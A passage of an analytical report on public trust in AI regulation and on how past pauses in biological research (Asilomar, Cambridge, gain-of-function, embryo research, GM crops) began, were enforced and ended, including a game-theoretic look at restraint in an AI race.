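Survey answers about trust in AI regulation probably reflect people's politics more than the quality of regulators. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI. In Germany, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78% of everyone else. In Turkey, 57%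 of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Few of these people can have compared how competently each authority inspects AI systems. Some may also have trusted a government because they expected it to regulate very little.

In a larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked 48,340 adults in 47 countries about AI regulation. The University of Melbourne ran the study online between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Overall, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

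| | Regulation is necessary | Existing safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 86% | 23% |
| India | 48% | 73% |

Finland had the highest demand for regulation and India the lowest. This makes the business-entry results hard to apply to AI, because Finland is one of the high-trust countries in those data. Finns may trust one another and their officials but not foreign AI companies, or they may expect more of the law.

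Across the survey, people who thought the safeguards were adequate also tended to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that good regulation is important for adoption. However, one of the four questions about safeguards asked whether they were enough to make the respondent feel comfortable with AI, which comes close to asking about trust. Also, 83% of people did not know of any law or policy on AI in their country, so most respondents rated the safeguards without knowing of any specific rules.

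### Democracy and trust in AI

In the Melbourne data, 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with 39% in rich ones. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) examines whether political systems might account for some of this gap by comparing the country averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10.

People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. After controls for income, education, age, sex and knowledge of AI, a democracy score five points higher was associated with ratings roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. The pattern held when the researchers used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. It also held for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness when they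 controlled for individualism, so individualism does not seem to explain it. The relationship between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically significant with the full set of controls.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live under unaccountable governments get used to decisions nobody explains. People in such countries may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The data cannot separate these explanations, and 47 countries is a small sample for a model with 11 explanatory variables. The measure of individualism was also missing for some countries, and not at random.

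Public distrust can change oversight policy only where voters have some power. A skeptical public in a democracy can demand rules, while a trusting public under an authoritarian government may have no say in how strict the rules are.

### Does trust in government carry over to AI?

Denmark and Romania make a useful comparison because they are both in the EU and so come under the same AI Act. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, combined several existing surveys of the two countries:

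| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the national government (spring 2026) | 59% | 31% |
| Trust parliament (spring 2026) | 67% | 25% |
| Trust the legal system (spring 2026) | 90% | 45% |
| Willing to trust AI (2024–25) | 41% | 45% |
| Think AI regulation is necessary (2024–25) | 71% | 70% |
| Think existing safeguards are adequate (2024–25) | 36% | 47% |

Danes trust their institutions far more than Romanians do, but demand for AI regulation is almost identical in the two countries. Romanians trust AI slightly more, though this may be due to the sample, in which 56% of Romanians and 45% of Danes had a degree. Romanians also rated the safeguards higher, although the same main law applies in both countries. National laws and enforcement may differ, but the gap is another sign that people's opinions of regulation are a poor guide to the regulation itself.

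A study of Chinese users seems to point the other way. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people between February and April 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and ChatGPT. People who trusted institutions more felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT and judged its competence and reliability more favorably. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among people with less institutional trust. But most respondents were young students, and all had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, which is unusual because ChatGPT is restricted in China.

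The two results are compatible, because a pattern among individuals need not appear among countries. In a 2025 survey, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries were not consistently more optimistic than low-trust ones (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026).

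People who trust their government can be more likely to like AI within each of two countries, even when AI is more popular in the country with less trust. In an invented example, 80% of people in one country trust the government. Of these, 40% like AI, compared with 20% of those who distrust the government, so 36% of the population likes AI. In the other country, only 30% trust the government. Of these, 60% like AI, compared with 40% of the rest, so 46% of the population likes it.

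Something other than trust must then raise enthusiasm in Romania. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favorable view of AI. They also suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, and others because they distrust officials and hope machines will replace them. Such distrust might help explain Romania's enthusiasm, but the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace anyone.

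Confidence in the regulation of technology seems to matter more than confidence in government generally. In the OECD data, the strongest predictor of optimism was the belief that government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This fits the delegation argument, though optimistic people may give favorable answers to both questions. None of these surveys tracked whether trust changed before a new law passed, so they cannot show that either trust or distrust produced oversight.

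### Calibrated trust

Many researchers and governments want to increase trust in AI. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object that much of the work toward this goal doesn't ask whether the systems deserve trust, and is likely to produce what they call "manufactured trust". They argue that unconditional distrust can damage public governance, but that some skepticism helps keep the people who develop and use AI accountable.

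Flanders and Nungsari's *Worthy of Trust?* (2026) recommends *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how trustworthy a body or system has shown itself to be. According to *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), people with too little trust give up useful services, while people with too much accept false answers or hand over sensitive information.

The two imaginary food agencies show what calibration requires. Suppose that each safe product brings a benefit of 1 and each dangerous one does harm *L*. Relying on the honest agency, which is right about 95 products in 100, is worthwhile if

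95 > 5 × *L*

or as long as a dangerous product does less than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. For the captured agency the condition is 60 > 40 × *L*, so *L* must be below 1.5. A campaign to increase trust would help people in the honest agency's country and hurt people in the other. The right amount of trust also depends on the stakes. Even the honest agency's approval would not be enough for a product that might kill thousands of people.

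The public, however, does not know these error rates. People who cannot judge a technology may be no better at judging its regulator, and most respondents in the Melbourne survey did not know that any AI rules existed. One answer is to have outside auditors retest a random sample of approved products and publish the results, so that people could compare agencies without understanding toxicology. People would have to trust the auditors, but competing auditors could check one another. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, use the term "watchful trust" in a similar spirit.

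An honest regulator may lose some support by being open, at least at first. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost others' trust. An agency that publishes its mistakes could lose trust in the same way, while a captured agency that hides them keeps its reputation. This is a reason to require audits of every regulator rather than leave audits voluntary.

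## Deliberate pauses in biological research: how they begin and what replaces them

Histories of particular decisions can sometimes show whether trust or distrust came before a new rule, because letters, votes and deadlines have dates. Surveys rarely show this. Biologists and their governments have paused research several times since 1974, leaving good records of what they feared and how each pause ended.

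### Who starts a pause, and what ends it

Researchers can start a pause by agreeing among themselves to put off certain experiments. Funders can withhold money, and governments can forbid the work. Voters can also impose a pause, as the Swiss did in 2005 when they approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops.

Who starts a pause largely determines how compliance is checked. Scientists who start one rely on colleagues to notice violations, whereas a funder can read grant reports and a government can send inspectors. Who starts it also determines who can ignore it, since a funder cannot enforce a pause on a company that pays for its own research.

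| Pause | Who started it | What it covered | Check on compliance | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Colleagues | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council | Higher-risk recombinant DNA work in the city | "Good faith" | Three months, while a citizens' board investigated |
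| Bird flu, 2012 | Researchers | Work that could help H5N1 spread among mammals | Colleagues | 60 days |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, 2014 | Federal government, as funder | New grants for work that could make them more dangerous | Control of grants | A new federal policy |
| "Dangerous gain-of-function research", 2025 | US president | Federally funded work on many disease agents | Control of grants, with bans on future funding | A new federal policy, due in 120 days |

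A fixed date is the clearest condition for ending a pause, but it may come before anyone has learned anything. If the pause is to end only once a particular question is answered, it may never end. A pause that waits for a new rule lasts until officials finish the rule, which took more than three years for the pause that began in 2014.

### Is restraint futile?

Many people think that pausing a useful technology is pointless, for reasons that go roughly like this:

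1. A useful technology gives an advantage to whoever builds it.
2. Rivals who want the advantage will build it even if one laboratory, company or country abstains.
3. Abstaining therefore does not prevent the technology and only cedes ground to rivals.

The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman defends a historical version of this argument in his book *The Coming Wave*. According to Harrison's (2023) summary in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Suleyman believes that technologies with many uses spread by default and that attempts to contain them eventually fail.

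The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases that seem to contradict the first two premises. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that states thought promising but gave up, including radiological weapons, weather control and nuclear-powered aircraft. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

Maas counts about 160 candidate cases in the whole survey. He says that many need much more analysis and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. Closer study would probably rule out some of the cases. His examples of delay include the flying shuttle, which weavers got only after five thousand years of weaving, but it came late because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone restrained it. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that gasoline cars were more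 masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

One also cannot infer from 160 cases how common restraint is. If states and inventors seriously considered 400 technologies over the same period, they held back from 40% of them, but if they considered 40,000, they held back from only 0.4%. Maas thinks he has undercounted, because people forget technologies that nobody built. He is probably right, but people also forget the thousands of ordinary technologies that went ahead without debate.

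The survey is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens. It is much weaker evidence against the first premise, because a government that drops a weapon as too expensive or redundant has decided that the weapon offers little advantage.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethical norms enforced by review boards held researchers back. However, AI Impacts doubts that drug companies could have captured much of the value of earlier vaccines. Most of the benefit would have gone to patients, who could not run trials, so perhaps nobody able to run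 one was strongly tempted to.

### Will rivals build it anyway?

The second premise treats a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that a race toward dangerous AI may have a different structure.

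In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To compare the choices, suppose that you win if you rush, and that extinction is worth 0 to you, a future led by your country 1, one led by the rival 0.5, and a shared one 0.75.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
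|---|---|---|
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| **You hold back** | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 |

You should rush if the rival rushes and hold back if the rival holds back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, you should hold back when

0.675 × *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5

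or when *q* is above about 63%. Whether rivals will build the technology anyway therefore depends partly on whether each side trusts the other, and a government that assumes the worst may bring it about.

Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is this favorable. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does. If the extinction risk were 1% in every case, rushing would be worth 0.99 and mutual restraint only about 0.74.

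### What a delay is worth

Even if rivals eventually build the technology, it does not follow that abstaining achieves nothing. Harrison points out that some of the containment efforts that Suleyman counts as failures lasted a very long time. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years.

Delay also has drawbacks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Assuming that safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he estimates that another year of delay would still be worthwhile if safety research in that year cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to those who care mainly about humanity's survival, and the higher to those who care mainly about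 people alive today.

It is harder to say how long a pause could last, because governments can find large data centers but not new ideas for using computers more efficiently. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up with leaders who had stopped. With a hundredth of the power, it would need 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. Faster progress would shorten both periods, and a pause that slowed research everywhere would lengthen them. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years is feasible, but doubts that one could last for decades.

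He also accepts that restraint can forfeit an advantage, such as democracies' lead over authoritarian rivals, and that an international body strong enough to enforce a pause could abuse its power. A pause also needs what he calls *green-lighting*, a way to approve the next step once it is safe. A national regulator can do this without building anything, just as aviation officials certify aircraft. It is much harder between hostile countries, because the inspectors would see secrets they might take home.

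The biologists of 1974 had rivals, and no international body could enforce their pause. But approving research was fairly easy for them, because a laboratory could show that it was safe without revealing anything valuable.

### The letter and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists worried about gene splicing for several years before they acted. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Paul Berg lectured on his research at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and that about eighty people then argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and in April 1974 Berg met a small group at MIT to plan a response.

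Berg and colleagues graded the risks in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter they published that July. They asked everyone to defer two types of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and bacterial toxins and the other involving animal viruses. For some work with animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice became the deadline.

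Some biologists thought caution would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had told an earlier meeting on virus hazards that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. He thought people who believed in that research should accept some risk, a position close to the one Wildavsky later took.

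The National Library of Medicine reports that many scientists protested against the letter but that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so it is safer to say that no violation came to light. The claim is still plausible because few groups could do the work, and their competitors would have recognized a forbidden experiment if it had been published.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. By then they were mostly debating how to resume the paused research, not whether to. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *CRISPR as agent* describes the four levels of physical containment as the meeting's most significant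 outcome. These levels allowed scientists to resume most of the work in suitable laboratories, while the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on these discussions.

The pause was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months, the leading researchers knew one another, and no company had yet invested heavily in the technique. It was easy to replace because the NIH paid for so much American biology that it could turn the scientists' advice into grant conditions without waiting for Congress. Maas observes in Verfassungsblog that some features that helped past restraint, such as a single institution in control and a long wait before any profit, are weak or absent in AI. Gene splicing soon lost them too, and a pause ten years later would have been much harder to organize. According to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*,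 commercial work came to account for at least 95% of the technique's use, and the federal guidelines did not bind private firms.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

The scientists who wanted to do the experiments had also decided which ones were safe. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected in an open letter to the Asilomar participants that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". The NIH committee that drafted the guidelines also consisted mainly of biomedical researchers.

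Critics found a good example in Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT. In February 1976 Harvard used the classified advertisements of a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory. Scheffler notes that the announcement did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a weekly paper ran a cover story about the plans, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, called public hearings. The first was on June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

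The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, reports that it applied only to experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, though some later accounts say it covered all recombinant DNA research. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

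Meanwhile, a board of residents investigated. Its members included a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse, and they heard both sides much as a jury would. The board said it wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard that no experiment could strictly meet. But it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

The council voted 9–0 in February 1977 to adopt the recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. It banned the most hazardous experiments, set up a committee that could visit laboratories, and required each institution to put an outside community member on its safety committee. The fine was $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year of violations, so the city's power to close a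 laboratory was a far more serious threat.

Distrust helped produce this regime. Cambridge Day mentions Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. It also quotes Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalling that people took the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt. This is one man's memory after 50 years, but it complicates the National Library of Medicine's view that the scientists' caution calmed the public. Announcing a pause may alarm people who distrust the scientists, even if it reassures others.

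The residents who distrusted Harvard got inspections rather than a ban, as one would expect where people distrust developers but trust the regulator. They probably found a board of their neighbors easier to trust than a committee of biologists. The city also had the capacity to regulate, because its long-standing public health powers let it act without a new state or federal law.

Companies came to value the rules. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from nearby sewers. Yet Biogen and many other companies expanded in Cambridge, where about 130 now hold permits for biological research. Scheffler argues that local rules helped firms by making public reactions more predictable. That may be true, although Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies under almost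 any rules.

National culture explains little about how recombinant DNA research was controlled, since the United States produced a voluntary pause, federal conditions on grants and a city law within three years. Congress also considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Culture may have affected the form of oversight. In 1976 Britain put trade unionists and representatives of the public on its national advisory group, while the American committee was still made up largely of scientists.

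### How federal review shrank

The NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* explains that the revision of December 1978 put the burden of proof on those who wanted special precautions. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe by 1982, and the committee, with less to do, looked for a new role and found one in human gene therapy.

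The NIH gradually phased out its special review of gene therapy trials. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed its first such trial in 1989, and from 1995 the NIH and the FDA jointly chose which trials the committee should examine. A patient's death in 1999 brought closer scrutiny. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how the NIH nevertheless narrowed the committee's work further in 2016, after outside experts advised that it review only truly novel trials. The NIH ended these reviews in 2019, while local safety committees and the FDA continued to oversee the research.

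This looks more like learning than neglect, because experience had settled the original question. If one experiment in 100,000 caused an outbreak, the chance of completing a million experiments without an outbreak would be about 1 in 22,000. A long safe record for a common technique is therefore strong evidence that its risk is low. A safe record could not settle the critics' broader questions about who should decide, and for what purposes.

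### The bird flu pause of 2012

In late 2011 a US advisory board learned that laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The board asked two journals to leave important details out of their papers on the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments time to discuss it.

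The organizers of the flu research pause had the example of Asilomar, and again a few laboratories did most of the research. But Berg and colleagues had spoken up before most of the worrying experiments took place. The flu researchers paused after the disputed studies were finished and awaiting publication, which made it easier to suspect them of protecting their field.

The sixty-day pause was also too short, because no government had oversight rules ready to replace it. The researchers extended the pause, and in January 2013 they ended it for countries that had decided how to oversee the work. The United States issued its funding rules the following month.

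A lack of legal authority, more than a lack of expertise, limited what officials could do. The American board could only advise the journals, and in March 2012 it reversed its advice after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government used an unlikely power, its export controls, to make the Dutch team apply for a license before sending its paper abroad.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next pause followed accidents in the summer of 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, but they made official assurances about laboratory safety harder to believe.

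In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

The government had promised to replace the pause with a policy. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and held public meetings. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Critics complained that the reviewers met in secret and examined only a handful of projects in the first few years. The pause, like the 1976 guidelines, was enforceable because the NIH was the main funder, but this also meant that the agency promoting the research helped decide which projects went to review.

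Experience could not settle this dispute as it had settled the one over recombinant DNA. Suppose that ten laboratories do such work and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a pandemic. That would be an alarming risk, but the chance of ten years without a pandemic would still be

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

When a feared accident is rare but enormous, a decade without one is almost as likely as it would be if the work were perfectly safe. People therefore have to judge the risk from models and expert opinion, and their conclusions depend on whether they trust the experts.

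### The executive order of May 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic badly damaged that trust. Many Americans came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where some research had received American money. Scientists still disagree about its origin, but the suspicion was enough to make gain-of-function research a partisan issue.

The Biden administration adopted a broader oversight policy in 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring that it be revised or replaced within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

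The NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected projects and in July suspended dozens of them, including tuberculosis studies that its staff had not considered dangerous. The new policy had not been published when its deadline passed in early September.

The biologists of 1974 defined their moratorium narrowly and had a strong interest in ending it. The 2025 pause was defined so broadly that researchers and officials disagreed about which work it covered. Officials controlled the condition for ending it but lost little by missing their deadline, and the researchers whose work was suspended could do nothing to meet that deadline themselves.

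The government could stop the work because it controlled the grants. Writing a replacement policy takes expertise and staff, and in March 2025 the administration had announced plans to cut about 1,200 jobs at the NIH. It is unclear whether the cuts caused the delay, because the White House science office was responsible for the policy.

Individualism is a poor explanation for the order on gain-of-function research, because the president who signed it promised 16 months later never to stifle AI. He probably treated the two fields differently partly because of distrust of virologists and partly because of money, since people expected AI, but not gain-of-function research, to support the stock market.

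## Embryo research and genetically modified crops: one culture, opposite decisions

In November 2004, 66% of Swiss voters approved a law that let scientists take stem cells from leftover human embryos. A year later, 56% voted to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of Swiss fields for five years. Swiss political culture cannot have changed much in twelve months, so something else must account for the difference. Britain and the United States also treated the two technologies differently:

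| | Embryo research | GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Licensed since 1991, up to day 14 | None grown commercially |
| United States | No federal funding, few limits on private work | Widely grown since 1996 |
| Germany | A crime since 1991 | Almost none grown |
| Switzerland | Allowed on leftover embryos, to obtain stem cells | Moratorium since 2005 |

A cause that applies equally to both technologies cannot by itself explain why a country accepts one and refuses the other. Culture may still matter if people hold beliefs about embryos that don't apply to corn, but such beliefs are much narrower than individualism or general caution.

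### How Britain came to license embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the public welcomed the birth at first but soon grew more critical of IVF. Treatment left spare embryos, and nobody had decided what scientists could do with them. Some people opposed all research on embryos, while others would have allowed it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

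In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research only in the first 14 days after fertilization, and declined to say whether an embryo is a person. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* traces the scientific case for this limit largely to the advice of the embryologist Anne McLaren. About 14 days after fertilization, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the future nervous system. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to think of it as one individual. Inspectors can also check a limit counted in days against a laboratory's records.

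The limit barely restricted scientists' work at the time. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* notes that keeping an embryo alive was then difficult, and that 14 days seemed more than enough. Two teams, one British and one American, first kept embryos alive for nearly that long in 2016.

Parliament did not accept the compromise easily. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but opponents stopped it from becoming law. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364–193 to allow the research. Many more members voted the second time, but the reversal was still large, and five years is too short for a change in national culture to explain it. Between the two votes, scientists and patients campaigned for research into inherited diseases. The Medical Research Council and the professional body for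 obstetricians also set up a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and approved research projects, so by 1990 Parliament could see roughly how licensing would work.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing in 1991. Clinics need a license to offer IVF, and scientists need a separate one for each research project, as *Emerging ethical perspectives* explains. The HFEA's chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors and embryo researchers must make up fewer than half of the other members. No such rule limited the role of the biologists who drafted the first American guidelines on recombinant DNA.

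### Approving mitochondrial donation in steps

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into another woman's egg, which has healthy mitochondria, so the embryo has DNA from three people.

Britain took more than a decade to allow mitochondrial replacement in treatment. In 2005 the HFEA licensed researchers in Newcastle to study the technique in the laboratory. In 2008 Parliament changed the law so that it could later permit treatment through regulations, without a new act. *Rendered invisible?* notes that until then research could continue but nobody could use the resulting embryos in treatment. According to *Research into Policy*, an HFEA expert panel reviewed the evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014. *The ethical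 challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques* describes the public consultations that the HFEA and the health department also held. Both houses of Parliament then approved the regulations in February 2015. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies.

Critics have questioned whether the debate was as good as its admirers believe. *Rendered invisible?* argues that it largely overlooked the women who would provide the eggs. Even so, few pauses have been designed so clearly. Only treatment had to wait. Researchers could meanwhile produce the evidence Parliament wanted, and a licensing body was ready to take over once Parliament agreed.

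The United States had a capable drug regulator, the FDA, but since December 2015 Congress has forbidden it to consider any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The FDA treats mitochondrial donation as genetic modification, so the ban covers it. The New York doctor John Zhang had a patient's embryo transferred in Mexico instead, and a boy was born there in 2016.

### Germany's ban and America's missing board

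Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in December 1990, a month after the British act became law. Anyone who uses a human embryo for a purpose other than its own preservation can go to prison for up to three years. Doctors may fertilize only as many eggs as they intend to transfer in one cycle, a limit that was meant to prevent spare embryos. The memory of Nazi medical experiments and eugenics gave Germans a reason for caution that the British did not share, and opposition to embryo research came from feminists and Greens as well as the churches.

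The German law is severe but needs little regulatory capacity, because prosecutors enforce it and no agency has to judge whether a project is worthwhile. Scientists may import embryonic stem cells for important research, but only cells created abroad before May 2007.

A US federal board proposed the 14-day limit before Warnock did. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* traces the limit to a 1979 report by the Ethics Advisory Board, which cautiously supported embryo research. Federal rules barred the government from funding IVF research that the board had not reviewed. The board's term ran out in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so no project could get the required review. This created a de facto moratorium on federal funding that lasted 13 years.

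Congress removed the requirement in 1993. A panel advising the National Institutes of Health then endorsed funding for some research within the 14-day limit. But in 1996 Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since. Private research remains legal in most states, and California's voters agreed in 2004 to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research.

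As a result, the same limit is a criminal law in Britain and only a convention in the United States. When the two teams ended their experiments in 2016, the British scientists were obeying the law, while the Americans were respecting what *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* calls an international norm. The article reports that both the American board and Warnock's committee held meetings and read hundreds of letters from the public. Public consultation cannot explain why only Britain acted on the advice. Abortion politics is a better explanation, because after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationally in 1973, any federal decision about embryos became part of the dispute over abortion.

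### American crops and existing agencies

In 1986 the White House decided that the United States did not need a new law for biotechnology. Under its Coordinated Framework, the Department of Agriculture would check whether a GM crop could become a plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate crops that produce their own insecticide, and the FDA would oversee food safety. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most GM foods like other foods and invited companies to consult it voluntarily before selling them.

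American farmers began planting GM soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996, and now grow them on more than 90% of the land used for these crops. Companies did not have to label the food until 2022, so for years most Americans ate it without knowing. In 2000 a GM corn approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products, but the scare faded and the regulatory system stayed in place.

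This approach was quick because the agencies already had scientists and legal powers. It also meant nobody asked the public or Congress whether they wanted the technology.

### Mad cow disease and the British shopper

During the 1980s, cattle feed made partly from dead cattle spread mad cow disease through British herds. The government repeatedly told people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, ministers announced that ten people had a new fatal brain disease, probably from eating infected beef. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

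An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed that the risk was remote, and they had been so anxious to prevent panic that people felt betrayed when the announcement came. The agriculture ministry was responsible both for supporting farmers and for protecting the people who ate their products. In the same decade, the HFEA did not have to promote an industry, and most of its members came from outside the field.

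The timing makes it harder to blame mad cow disease for the rejection of GM food. A month before the announcement, two supermarket chains had begun selling a paste made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste. It sold well for about two more years. In late 1996 the first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. British newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food" in early 1999, and by that summer the main supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. Mad cow disease probably did not make people refuse GM food at once, but when a new alarm came, they had little trust left in officials' assurances.

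The British government never shared this hostility. It agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting while researchers studied the effects on farmland wildlife. The results in 2003 were unfavorable for GM beet and oilseed rape but favorable for GM maize. *UK defeat on move to widen GM food sales* (Osborn, 2003) reported that British officials voted in Brussels that December to let a GM sweet corn onto the European market, but lost. In 2004 the government approved one GM maize for planting, with conditions, but Bayer, its maker, abandoned it within weeks. British ministers thus supported both embryo research and GM crops, and the different treatment came mostly from shoppers and supermarkets.

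### The European moratorium

European Union law allowed companies to sell approved GM crops, but from October 1998 the EU approved no new ones. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

Five of the 15 governments could do this because larger countries had more votes and an approval needed 62 out of 87. The five had 30 between them, which left

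87 − 30 = 57

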